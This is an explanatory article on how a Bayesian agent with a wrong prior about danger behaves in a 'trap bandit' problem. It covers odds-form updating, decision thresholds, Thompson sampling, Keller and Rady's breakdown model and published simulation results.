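# How a Wrong Prior About Danger Affects a Bayesian Agent

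## The agent, the dangerous world and the prior

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that expresses its uncertainty as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence. The probabilities it starts with are its prior, and the revised ones are its posterior. One of the earliest uses was in clinical trials, where a doctor has to treat patients while still learning which treatment works. The same mathematics is now used in online advertising, pricing and much of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards.

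A poor prior does little harm when mistakes have small consequences and evidence is plentiful. It matters far more when the agent may be in a world with a rare and very large loss, because the agent must decide whether to risk that loss before it has any experience of its own. The agent will take the risk too often if it underestimates the probability of danger, and will pass up rewards it could have had safely if it overestimates it.

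In the simplest version, a world is either safe or dangerous, and its type stays the same throughout a run, which is one sequence of decisions from start to finish. The agent begins with a point prior, a single number for the probability that its world is dangerous. This number can differ from the true frequency of danger, which is the share of dangerous worlds among all those the agent might find itself in.

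### Bayes' rule in odds form

For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, so a prior of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Revising a belief then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence in a dangerous world divided by its probability in a safe one. Evidence that is twice as probable in a dangerous world raises the odds of danger from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, a probability of roughly 2%. Evidence that is equally probable in both worlds has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

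The prior enters this calculation once, as a factor, and later evidence never removes it. If one agent has a prior of 0.99 and another has a prior of 0.01, their odds differ by a factor of 9,801. If they watch the same events, their odds keep differing by exactly that factor as long as both world types remain possible. The gap between their probabilities can shrink, because overwhelming evidence pushes both probabilities close to 0 or both close to 1, where the agents act alike.

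### The trap bandit

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent has a fixed set of actions called arms. At each step the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's beliefs change over time in such a problem while the environment does not, which makes bandits convenient for studying beliefs on their own.

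The trap bandit is a small problem of this sort. It has two arms, one that yields 1 with probability 0.7 and another that yields 1 with probability 0.3. Both otherwise yield 0. A fair coin toss before the run determines which arm is which, and a second, independent draw determines whether the world is safe or dangerous. In a dangerous world, the 0.7 arm is also the trap arm, which means each pull has a small chance, called the hazard rate, of yielding −1000. The agent knows these rules but sees neither draw. The run continues after a catastrophe and both arms stay available, so the agent can still switch away from the trap arm.

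The published text on the trap bandit does not give the hazard rate or the length of a run, but both can be deduced from the results. In a safe world, each pull of the wrong arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The largest total loss in the mostly safe runs is 40, which suggests that a run has 100 steps. In the mostly dangerous runs, the largest total loss is 960, or 9.6 per step, and 9.6 is also the smallest loss in those results. If the hazard rate is h, a pull of the trap arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 1000h, against 0.3 for the other arm. The difference is 9.6 when h is 0.01. Any numbers that depend on these two values are calculations, not published findings.

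| World type | Arm | Chance of 1 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −1000 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Better-paying | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Safe | Lower-paying | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Dangerous | Better-paying (trap arm) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | −9.3 |
| Dangerous | Lower-paying | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 |

One catastrophe loses an agent ten times the most it could win in a run. Yet the two types of world look almost identical to the agent. The only visible difference is in one arm, where a dangerous world moves a hundredth of the probability from an outcome of 0 to an outcome of −1000.

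### What the agent learns from one pull

Suppose the agent already knows which arm gives more reward, has a prior of 0.01 for danger, and pulls that arm once.

If the arm pays 1, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.70 = 1. The odds of danger stay at 1 to 99, so even a string of wins is no evidence about the world type. If the arm pays 0, the ratio is 0.29/0.30, or about 0.967, which is slight evidence of safety. The odds fall from 0.01010 to 0.00976, and the probability of danger falls from 1% to 0.967%. If the arm yields −1000, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0, because that outcome cannot happen in a safe world. The probability of danger then jumps to 1 for any prior above zero.

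An agent that recorded only whether a catastrophe had happened would multiply its odds of danger by 0.99/1.00 = 0.99 after each uneventful pull. A hundred uneventful pulls would multiply the odds by 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.366. Counting wins and zeros separately gives nearly the same result, 0.362 with the typical 30 zeros. An agent that began at even odds would still put the probability of danger at about 27% after those 100 pulls.

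A pull without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety because it is the usual outcome. Before the pull, the agent with a prior of 0.01 expects a catastrophe with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. A catastrophe would raise its probability of danger by 0.99, while a pull without one would lower it by about 0.0001. These changes cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities, because a Bayesian agent cannot expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction. But this holds only under the agent's own probabilities. If danger is much more frequent than the prior allows, catastrophes will happen more often than the agent expects, and the changes will no longer cancel on average.

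The agent also has to learn which arm pays better, and it learns this much faster. A win multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the better-paying one by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and a zero divides them by about as much. Ten pulls with seven wins and three zeros leave odds of about 30 to 1. The agent can learn this by pulling only one arm, because identifying either arm identifies the other. A catastrophe reveals both that the world is dangerous and which arm pays better, because only the better-paying arm in a dangerous world can produce one.

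While the agent is still unsure which arm pays more, the questions of order and danger overlap slightly. A zero on the first pull has a likelihood ratio for danger of 0.495/0.500 = 0.99, because the agent may have pulled the harmless arm. After that first zero, a win on the same arm has a ratio of about 0.993 instead of exactly 1. These effects disappear as the order becomes clear. Pulls of the lower-paying arm then give no evidence about danger, since its payouts are the same in both world types, so the agent can learn whether the risky action is dangerous only by taking it.

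### Regret

Agents can be compared by their regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses relative to one that knew the true world from the start. Murphy defines the regret of a policy the same way. In the trap bandit, the informed agent pulls the arm with the higher reward in a safe world and the other arm in a dangerous one. Each pull of the wrong arm adds 0.4 to the regret in a safe world and 9.6 in a dangerous one.

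These regret figures are averages over luck. An agent that pulls the trap arm five times and escapes unharmed still has a regret of 48. An agent that meets a catastrophe on its first pull and never pulls the arm again has a regret of 9.6, although it actually lost 1000. Regret therefore measures how good the agent's choices were given the world it was in.

### Three ways of acting on a belief

An agent's actions depend on its decision rule as well as its posterior. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward under its current beliefs. If it knows the order of the arms and believes the probability of danger is 1%, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so the agent takes the risk. If it believes the probability is one half, that arm's expected reward is −4.3, and the agent avoids it. A greedy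 agent ignores what it could learn from a pull. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, warn that such a rule, which they call myopic, may lock the agent into an inferior action too early.

The statistician William Thompson introduced Thompson sampling in 1933. At each step, the agent draws one possible world at random from its posterior and acts as if that world were the true one. The probability that it chooses an arm therefore equals the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. The agent tries different arms while it is unsure and settles on one as its uncertainty falls, so it explores without an explicit plan to do so.

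Matching probabilities this way ignores the stakes, which are very uneven in the trap bandit. At a 50% probability of danger, an agent using Thompson sampling pulls the risky arm on half its steps. Its calculated expected regret is 2.5 per step, against 0.2 for the greedy agent, which avoids the arm. At a 1% probability of danger, the randomness instead makes the Thompson sampling agent avoid the risky arm on one step in a hundred.

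Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many wrong choices, on average, as any other policy. They assume that the prior is right and that the arms are independent, so that pulling one reveals nothing about the others. The arms of the trap bandit are not independent. More importantly, the guarantee covers the number of mistakes regardless of their size, so a loss of 0.4 counts the same as a loss of 9.6.

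The farsighted agent, also called Bayes-optimal, maximises expected reward over the whole run. It treats its own belief as part of its situation, works out how each possible outcome of each pull would change that belief, and reasons backwards from the last step to the first. It may accept a pull with a low expected immediate reward if the information is likely to bring enough extra reward later to make up for it. On the last step it acts like the greedy agent, because there are no later pulls in which to use what it learns.

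This planning takes a lot of computation. For a bandit whose arms give rewards of 0 or 1, Murphy says the number of belief states grows as the length of the run raised to twice the number of arms, and presents Thompson sampling as the usual approximation. The Gittins index is an efficient shortcut that scores each arm separately, but as Dai and colleagues note, it fails where one action is informative about several alternatives, as it is here. The trap bandit is small enough to solve without a shortcut. Two arms and 100 steps allow about 4.6 million combinations of wins and zeros, by calculation, which an ordinary computer can work through.

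### Wrong weights and missing worlds

All three rules take the prior as given, but a prior can be wrong in two ways. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) considers worlds drawn from one distribution and an agent that calculates with another. A prior is misspecified, in the sense that matters for the trap bandit, if it includes the true world type but gives it a probability different from its true frequency. A prior of 0.01 on the dangerous world is misspecified if 99 worlds in 100 are dangerous, but correct if 1 in 100 is, even when the agent happens to meet that one. A catastrophe in a single run therefore does not show that the prior was wrong, because the prior has to be compared with the whole population of worlds.

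A misspecified model is a different kind of error. Dai and colleagues call a model misspecified when no candidate on the agent's list matches the true distribution of rewards for every action. Suppose the lower-paying arm carried the chance of −1000, a case that the agent's list leaves out. After the first catastrophe, the agent would be certain that the arm it had just pulled was the better-paying one. Changing the weights on the list could not help, because the correct candidate is missing.

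Experience does not always correct this kind of error. Dai and colleagues studied an agent that uses Thompson sampling with two candidate models, both of which may be false. In their example, a firm has two theories of demand, one favouring a high price and the other a low one. If each price produces sales figures that support the theory favouring it, the firm settles permanently on one price, possibly the wrong one. If the figures instead count against that theory, the firm keeps switching between the two prices forever.

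The vocabulary varies between fields. In economics, *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) uses "misspecified prior" for a prior that assigns probability 0 to the true state of the world. Such a prior belongs with the misspecified models, because no finite likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero.

Simchowitz and colleagues explain that, over a very long run, an agent can correct a misspecified prior as long as the prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning some probability, however small, on the world the agent is really in. They add that many real runs are short, such as those of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. In the trap bandit, an agent with a prior of 0.99 on danger in a safe world would need 458 uneventful pulls of the better-paying arm to bring its belief down to even odds, but a run has only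 100 steps. The argument also assumes that the agent keeps collecting evidence about which world it is in.

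## The probability of danger at which the best action changes

A prior affects an agent's behavior only by determining whether it pulls the risky arm. To judge whether a prior is harmfully wrong, we first need to know the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which avoiding the risky arm is better than pulling it. Two agents whose priors are on the same side of the threshold make the same first choice, however far apart their priors are. The calculations below assume that the agent already knows which arm gives the higher reward, since about ten pulls are usually enough to learn this.

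### A single choice

Suppose the agent will make only one pull. Let g be the extra reward from the risky arm in a safe world, h the hazard rate, and L the loss in a catastrophe. In a safe world, the risky arm gains g on average compared with the other arm. In a dangerous world, it also has a chance h of losing L, so the average gain is g − hL. If the agent's probability of danger is p, the expected gain is g − p × hL. This is zero when p equals

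threshold = g / (hL)

In the trap bandit, the threshold is 0.4 / (0.01 × 1000) = 0.04, or 4%. The risky arm is worth 0.1 more than the other arm at a 3% probability of danger and 0.1 less at 5%.

The same rule is standard in forecasting and medicine. According to *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021), people who act on forecasts minimise their expected expense if they take protective action only when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. In the trap bandit, the protective action is avoiding the risky arm, which gives up 0.4 per step and prevents an expected loss of 10. Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is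 the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With B = 9.6 and H = 0.4, this formula also gives 4%.

The 4% threshold is for the probability that the world is dangerous. At that threshold, the chance that the next pull ends in a catastrophe is only 0.04 × 0.01, or one in 2,500. An agent that compared the chance of a catastrophe with 4% would take the risky arm even if it were certain of danger, because the chance would still be only 1%. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine. If doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, they count that outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the harm the disease does.

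### A run of many steps

In a longer run, the agent can use what it learns. For example, it can pull the risky arm until the first catastrophe and then switch to the other arm for the rest of the run. In a safe world, no catastrophe happens, so the agent gains gT over T steps.

In a dangerous world, the agent certainly makes the first pull. It makes the second with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Adding these up over T steps gives

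expected pulls = (1 − (1 − h)^T) / h

Each pull loses hL − g on average. Over 100 steps, the agent makes about 63.4 pulls at an average loss of 9.6, for a total of about 609. Its gain in a safe world would be 40. The trial breaks even when (1 − p) × 40 = p × 609, which gives a threshold of about 6%. The general formula is

threshold = gT / (gT + (hL − g)(1 − (1 − h)^T)/h)

With T = 1, this reduces to g/(hL). The table gives calculated values for the trap bandit with runs of different lengths.

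| Steps in the run | Gain from trying in a safe world | Expected loss from trying in a dangerous world | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 4% |
| 100 | 40 | 609 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 960 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 960 | 81% |

The threshold rises with the length of the run because the expected loss from trying the arm is capped, while the gain keeps growing. In a dangerous world, the first catastrophe comes after 100 pulls on average and the agent then stops, so its expected loss cannot exceed 960. In a safe world, the agent gains another 0.4 with every additional step. That gain reaches 960 at 2,400 steps, so in a run of that length, trying the arm breaks even at a 50% probability of danger. This reasoning assumes that the agent survives the catastrophe with all its options still available, so a fatal catastrophe needs a different threshold.

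The best plan is either to pull the risky arm until the first catastrophe or never to pull it. Each additional planned pull adds the same 0.4 in a safe world, but its expected loss in a dangerous world keeps falling, because the agent is more likely to have already stopped. So if one more pull is worth planning, the pull after it is worth even more. Starting later would only leave fewer steps in which to benefit.

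This argument leaves out the slight evidence of safety in each zero. An agent that counted zeros could do marginally better by stopping after an unusually long string of wins, which would raise its threshold very slightly.

### The value of learning

A greedy agent uses the 4% threshold at every step, while a farsighted agent in a 100-step run uses about 6% at the start. Between these values, only the farsighted agent starts by pulling the risky arm. At a 5% probability of danger, the greedy agent expects to lose 0.1 if it pulls the risky arm next, so it pulls the other arm. It learns nothing from that arm, so it makes the same choice for the whole run.

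At this probability, an agent that had to pull the risky arm for all 100 steps would lose 10 on average, while an agent that can stop after a catastrophe gains 7.6. The ability to stop is therefore worth 17.6, all of which comes from the dangerous worlds, where stopping avoids an average of 36.6 pulls.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson. Evidence about danger in the trap bandit is not free. The farsighted threshold is the probability of danger at which the value of the evidence equals the expected loss from collecting it.

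The agent also has to estimate this worth using its own prior. Given a prior probability of danger of 0.01, it correctly calculates that it should expect to gain about 34 by trying the risky arm over 100 steps. But if 99% of worlds are in fact dangerous, it will lose about 602 on average.

### What a wrong prior costs

The cost of a wrong prior is the expected reward that an agent loses compared with one that has the correct prior and follows the same rule. Let q be the true frequency of danger, and let D be the expected loss from trying the risky arm in a dangerous world. Over many worlds, trying the arm gains (1 − q)gT − qD on average, compared with avoiding it. Since the threshold is gT/(gT + D), this gain can also be written as

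gain from trying = (gT + D) × (threshold − q)

The gain is positive when the true frequency is below the threshold and negative when it is above. If the prior and the true frequency are on the same side, the agent makes the choice that a correct prior would have recommended, and the error costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the agent makes the wrong choice and the cost is

cost of a wrong prior = (gT + D) × distance of the true frequency from the threshold

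For the trap bandit with 100 steps, gT + D is about 649. The prior does not appear in the formula because it only determines which choice the agent makes. The following three cases are calculations.

| Prior | True frequency | What the agent does | What a correct prior recommends | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.99 | Avoids the risky arm | Avoid it | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | Tries the risky arm | Avoid it | about 602 |
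| 0.99 | 0.01 | Avoids the risky arm | Try it | about 34 |

In the first case, the prior is 92 percentage points too low but does no harm. A prior of 0.06, only one point lower, would cause a loss of 602. The priors in the other two cases are both wrong by 98 points, but one causes about 18 times as much loss as the other because the threshold is close to zero, so a true frequency of 0.99 is much farther from it than one of 0.01.

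In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the threshold is 81% and gT + D is 4,960. An agent with a prior of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.99 loses about 910, while one with a prior of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.01 loses about 3,950. The prior of 0.07, which was harmless in the shorter run, is now below the threshold, so an agent with that prior also loses about 910. Whether a prior is good enough depends on how long the agent can use what it learns, and so does whether underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it.

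These losses are slightly smaller than regret, because even an agent with a correct prior has some regret, since it does not know which world it is in. When 99% of worlds are dangerous, an agent with a prior of 0.01 has an expected regret of about 602.5. An agent with the correct prior has an expected regret of 0.4, because it avoids the better arm in the few worlds that are safe.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) introduced the trap bandit in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their simulations provide a check on these figures. They gave a greedy agent a prior of 0.01 in an environment where 99% of worlds were dangerous. Its catastrophe rate was 65%, close to the calculated 63%. Its median regret was 609.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 509 to 739, which includes the calculated median of about 660 in dangerous worlds.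 The simulated agent also had to learn which arm gave the higher reward, so an exact match would be surprising.

The cost formula is a case of a more general result about forecasts. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) study a score that depends on a threshold for action. A forecast scores zero if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the outcome. Otherwise, its penalty is the distance between the outcome and the threshold. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average penalty over many cases, minus the average penalty of a correct forecast, is the distance between the true frequency and the threshold, as in the trap bandit.

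Ehm and colleagues also show that squared error is an average of such scores over all possible thresholds, so it is a reasonable measure of a prior when nobody knows what decision the prior will be used for. For a known decision it can mislead. In the 100-step run, two errors with the same squared error, 0.96, lead to losses of 602 and 34, and the harmless prior of 0.07 has a squared error of 0.85. The loss formula also assumes that the agent switches actions at a threshold, which an agent using Thompson sampling does not do.

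### Keller and Rady's theory of breakdowns

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives a general theory of this kind of choice, in which an agent can use a safe machine with a known running cost or a risky machine with an unknown failure rate. Their example is the choice of batteries for aircraft. Lithium-ion batteries are lighter than nickel-cadmium ones, but Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350 after a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

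In the simplest version, a good risky machine never fails, so one failure proves that the machine is bad. Keller and Rady call such failures conclusive. They show that if the agent's probability that the risky machine is bad is at or below a cutoff, the agent should use that machine until it first fails. Otherwise, the agent should use the safe machine from the start. A catastrophe in the trap bandit is conclusive in the same way.

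Their model has no last step. The agent instead discounts future costs at a rate r, which has the same effect as a run that ends at a random time and lasts 1/r on average. In the letters used above, let g be the running cost of the safe machine, h the failure rate of a bad risky machine, and L the average cost of a failure. Using the safe machine forever costs g/r. A good risky machine costs nothing. A bad one eventually costs L for the first failure plus g/r for using the safe machine from then on. Because this cost comes later, discounting reduces it on average to a fraction h/(r + h) of its full size. The two choices are equally good when

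p × h/(r + h) × (L + g/r) = g/r

Solving for p gives the single-agent cutoff:

cutoff = (r + h)g / ((rL + g)h)

With the trap bandit's numbers, the calculated cutoff is about 8% when the average run lasts 100 steps, 31% at 1,000 and 81% at 10,000. These values are close to the thresholds for runs of fixed length. For an agent that considers only the current step, the cutoff falls to g/(hL), or 4%.

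The cutoff rises further when agents share what they learn. Keller and Rady also consider several agents who see one another's results and whose machines are either all good or all bad. By their formula, ten cooperating agents have the same cutoff as one agent whose average run is ten times as long, so the cutoff rises from 8% to 31% in the 100-step case. If each agent pursues only its own interests, they stop trying the risky machine at a lower probability of danger than this, because each would rather learn from the others' attempts. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all of them follow the same strategy, they still try the risky machine at some probabilities of danger where a lone agent would not.

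### Why the value function has a kink

A value function gives the best expected result for each belief the agent might hold. In Keller and Rady's model, this is the lowest expected cost. Below the cutoff, the agent follows the same plan until the first failure, so the cost rises in proportion to the probability that the machine is bad. The cost is constant above the cutoff because the agent uses the safe machine.

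The graph for the trap bandit has the same shape, but it shows gains instead of costs. Over 100 steps, the best plan gains 40 if danger is impossible. This gain falls by about 6.5 for each percentage point added to the probability of danger, until it reaches zero at the threshold of about 6%. Above the threshold the gain stays at zero, so the slope changes abruptly at that point, which forms the kink.

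In many problems about when to stop, the two parts of the value function meet smoothly, as in an earlier model by Keller, Rady and Martin Cripps where the risky option occasionally produces a breakthrough. An agent at the cutoff that sees no breakthrough becomes more pessimistic, so its belief moves into the range where it should stop. With breakdowns, an agent at the cutoff that sees no failure becomes more optimistic, so its belief moves away from that range.

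This creates a kink in the value function because the value of information jumps at the cutoff. If an agent slightly above the cutoff tries the risky machine for a moment, it will still choose the safe machine next. A failure would make it more pessimistic, and the absence of one would make it only a little more optimistic. The information is therefore worth nothing. At the cutoff itself, the risky machine still has a higher expected immediate loss than the safe one, so the information must be worth enough to make up the difference. This positive value comes from the gradual improvement in the agent's prospects while no failure occurs. That improvement depends on the slope of the value function, so the slope must jump too.

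Because the best action changes at a threshold, a small difference in a wrong prior can determine a whole run. In the 100-step trap bandit, an agent that starts with a 6.2% probability of danger never pulls the risky arm. At 6.1%, the agent starts pulling it, and only a catastrophe will make it stop, because each uneventful pull makes it more confident that the arm is safe.

### When the evidence is less clear or comes from elsewhere

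If a good machine also fails occasionally, one failure no longer proves that the machine is bad. The agent may reasonably continue after a failure, so the value of starting depends on what it would do after each possible series of failures. Keller and Rady prove that there is still a single cutoff, at which the value function has a kink, but the cutoff has no closed formula.

The cutoff also changes if the agent can learn about danger without taking the risk. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) extends the model to an agent that can investigate a risky arm while using a safe one. With the trap bandit's numbers and an average run of 100 steps, the paper's formula gives the same cutoff of about 8% when the agent can learn only by taking the risk. If the agent could learn half as fast from the safe arm as from the risky one, the cutoff would be about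 5%. If it could learn just as fast, the cutoff would be 4%, the same as for a single choice. The agent accepts a higher probability of danger than it would in a single choice only to the extent that taking the risk gives it information it could not otherwise get.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology whose dangers become clearer as its use expands, but also with time alone. Because the expansion cannot be reversed, expanding slowly can be worthwhile even when expanding at once looks better on present evidence.

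## Too little probability on danger

An agent that starts with a 1% prior on danger when 99% of worlds are dangerous takes the risk from the start, because its prior is below the 4% threshold. In almost every run, it then loses 9.6 on average each time it pulls the higher-reward arm. It can find out that it is wrong only by continuing to pull that arm.

### Growing confidence in a dangerous world

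The agent first has to work out which arm pays more. A greedy agent with this prior pulls whichever arm currently looks better. By calculation, it pulls the lower-paying arm about three times in a run and the trap arm on all the other steps, unless a catastrophe stops it.

Each uneventful pull of the trap arm multiplies the agent's odds of danger by about 0.99, so 100 such pulls lower its probability of danger from 1% to about 0.4%. An agent with the correct prior of 99% that saw the same payouts would still put the probability at 97%. This is accurate because 97% of the worlds in this population that produce 100 uneventful pulls are dangerous.

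A hundred uneventful pulls are too few to rule out a hazard rate of 1%. Drug regulators have the same problem with rare side effects and use the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If a side effect does not appear in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. For 100 uneventful pulls, that limit is 3%, three times the actual hazard rate. It takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

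The table tracks the agent in a dangerous world, assuming it already knows the order of the arms. All values are calculated. The last column averages over all runs, including those in which a catastrophe has already made the agent stop.

| Steps | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Probability of danger if there has been none | Expected regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00% | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.91% | 92 |
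| 50 | 61% | 0.61% | 379 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.37% | 609 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05% | 913 |

The agents' beliefs move towards the truth on average over many runs. After one pull in a dangerous world, the average probability of danger rises from 1% to about 2%. But the rise comes from the one agent in a hundred that has become certain of danger, while the other 99 have become slightly more confident of safety. For the first 68 pulls, more than half of the agents are further from the truth than when they started.

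Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove that if an agent uses Thompson sampling, the expected value of 1 divided by its probability for the true model never changes. The same holds for any Bayesian agent pulling the trap arm. Here the true model is the dangerous world, so the quantity starts at 1/0.01 = 100. Each pull has a 1% chance of a catastrophe, which would make the agent certain of the danger and reduce the quantity to 1. The other 99% of the time, the first pull is uneventful, and the agent becomes slightly less convinced of the danger, which raises the quantity to 101. The average over the two outcomes is still 100.

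In the 37% of dangerous worlds where no catastrophe occurs within 100 pulls, the agent ends the run assigning even less probability to danger than it did at the start.

### The experiment in mostly dangerous worlds

Aryal and colleagues simulated this situation. They set the true frequency of danger at 0.99 and drew a new world for each run. Some Bayesian agents had the correct prior of 0.99, while the others had a prior of 0.01. They tested each prior with a greedy agent and a Thompson sampling agent, and all the agents had the same prior about the order of the arms. They calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the simulated worlds to see how much the results vary.

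| Prior | Decision rule | Catastrophe rate | Median regret (95% interval) | 95th percentile of regret (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (correct) | Greedy | 4.0% | 9.6 (9.6 to 9.6) | 144.0 (96.5 to 183.4) |
| 0.99 (correct) | Thompson sampling | 7.5% | 28.8 (28.8 to 38.4) | 124.8 (96.0 to 154.6) |
| 0.01 (wrong) | Greedy | 65.0% | 609.6 (508.8 to 739.2) | 960.0 (950.4 to 960.0) |
| 0.01 (wrong) | Thompson sampling | 64.5% | 595.2 (499.2 to 739.2) | 950.4 (940.8 to 950.4) |

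An infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worse type of world instead of using a prior on danger, got the same results as the greedy agent with the correct prior.

With the wrong prior, the greedy agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, close to the calculated 63% (1 − 0.99^100). All the published rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 runs, and with that many runs chance could easily produce a gap of two percentage points.

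The published median regret of 609.6 almost equals the calculated mean of 609, which is about 63 trap pulls at 9.6 each. The match is partly luck, because the calculated median is about 660.

With the correct prior, a greedy agent looks for the lower-paying arm instead. It does not know at first which arm that is, so it starts with the trap arm half the time. A calculation gives an average of about three trap pulls before it settles on the harmless arm, which should produce a catastrophe in about 3% of runs. The published rate is 4%, and the median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single trap pull. A correct prior on danger cannot prevent these early pulls, because the agent still has to learn which arm pays less.

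### Expected losses and actual losses

Aryal and colleagues count expected losses, so none of their regret figures exceeds 960, even though a catastrophe takes 1000 from the agent. Regret measured this way is usually called pseudo-regret. The standard reason for using it, given in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), is that it makes more sense to compare an agent with the action that is best on average than with the one that happened to do best.

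According to *Conservative Bandits* (2016), regret and pseudo-regret are equal in expectation. This holds in the trap bandit. In a dangerous world, the agent with the wrong prior loses 1000 in 63.4% of runs, or 634 on average. It also collects an extra 0.4 on each of about 63 pulls, or 25 in total. The difference is 609, the same as before.

But the two measures are spread across runs very differently. An agent that pulls the trap arm 100 times unharmed has a pseudo-regret of 960, although it has earned about 40 more than it would have from the other arm. The highest regrets therefore come mostly from runs where nothing went wrong. The catastrophe rate is a better guide than regret to how often an agent suffered a large loss.

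### Why Thompson sampling barely helps

Thompson sampling made almost no difference in this experiment, although its random exploration might be expected to help an agent with a wrong prior. The catastrophe rate fell from 65.0% to 64.5%, which would be one run out of 200, and the intervals for median regret overlap almost completely.

An agent using Thompson sampling avoids the trap arm when it samples a dangerous world. With a prior of 0.01 on danger, this happens on only about one step in a hundred at first, and less often as uneventful pulls accumulate. A run of 100 uneventful steps contains about 0.6 such samples on average. Random sampling protects the agent very little because it depends on the same wrong probability that misleads the greedy agent.

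With the correct prior, Thompson sampling does worse than the greedy agent at the median, with a regret of 28.8 (three trap pulls) against 9.6 (one trap pull). This is because, while it is unsure which arm is the trap, it sometimes pulls the arm that is probably the trap, whereas the greedy agent always picks the one that is probably harmless. Thompson sampling also continues to draw a safe world on about 1% of steps, which adds about one trap pull over 100 steps. Its calculated average is about five trap pulls, against about three for the greedy agent.

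Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) note in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that greedier rules usually do better in problems that need little active exploration. The trap bandit with a correct prior is such a problem, because pulling either arm reveals the order and the agent already has good reason to avoid the risk.

At the 95th percentile, the ranking is reversed, with a loss of 124.8 for Thompson sampling and 144.0 for the greedy agent. A greedy agent misled by its first few payouts pulls the trap arm on every step until later payouts correct its estimate, while Thompson sampling divides its pulls between the arms. That would explain Thompson sampling's smaller loss in the unluckiest runs, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that the difference is real.

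### Why the total cost has a limit

Regret builds up fastest at the start, when every agent with the wrong prior is still pulling the trap arm. Regret in each run stops growing at the first catastrophe, so the average across runs grows more slowly over time. The first step adds 9.6 to expected regret and the hundredth adds about 3.5.

However long the run, the expected total cannot exceed 960. In the letters of the threshold formula, where g is the extra reward per pull, h the hazard rate and L the loss in a catastrophe, the limit is

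maximum expected regret = (hL − g)/h = L − g/h

An agent that keeps going until it learns the truth suffers one catastrophe and loses 1000. Before that, it makes 100 pulls on average, each yielding an extra 0.4, so it gains 40 and its expected net loss approaches 960 as the run gets longer. If the hazard rate were half as high, the agent would make 200 pulls on average before its catastrophe, and the limit would be 920, almost the same. The hazard rate therefore mainly affects when the loss comes, provided the run is long enough for a catastrophe to occur.

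The size of the underestimate makes no difference once a greedy agent's prior is clearly below the threshold. An agent with a prior of one in a million loses 609 in a dangerous 100-step run, the same as an agent with a prior of 0.01, because one catastrophe convinces either agent of the danger.

In most learning problems, by contrast, a more confident mistake takes longer to correct. In *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026) prove that a confidently wrong prior causes a minimum loss, which rises with the logarithm of the prior odds in favour of the wrong option. The result applies to agents that, given any two options, are at least as likely to choose the one they think more likely to be the best.

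Their example is a chemotherapy drug with eight possible doses, where the prior puts 80% probability on a dose that is wrong for the patient. Before identifying the right dose with 99% confidence, the agent must lose at least as much as it would from about 30 treatments at a slightly inferior dose. By their formula, making the prior on the right dose ten times smaller adds the equivalent of seven or eight such treatments to this minimum loss. Each treatment provides only a little evidence, so the agent needs more of them to overcome a stronger prior.

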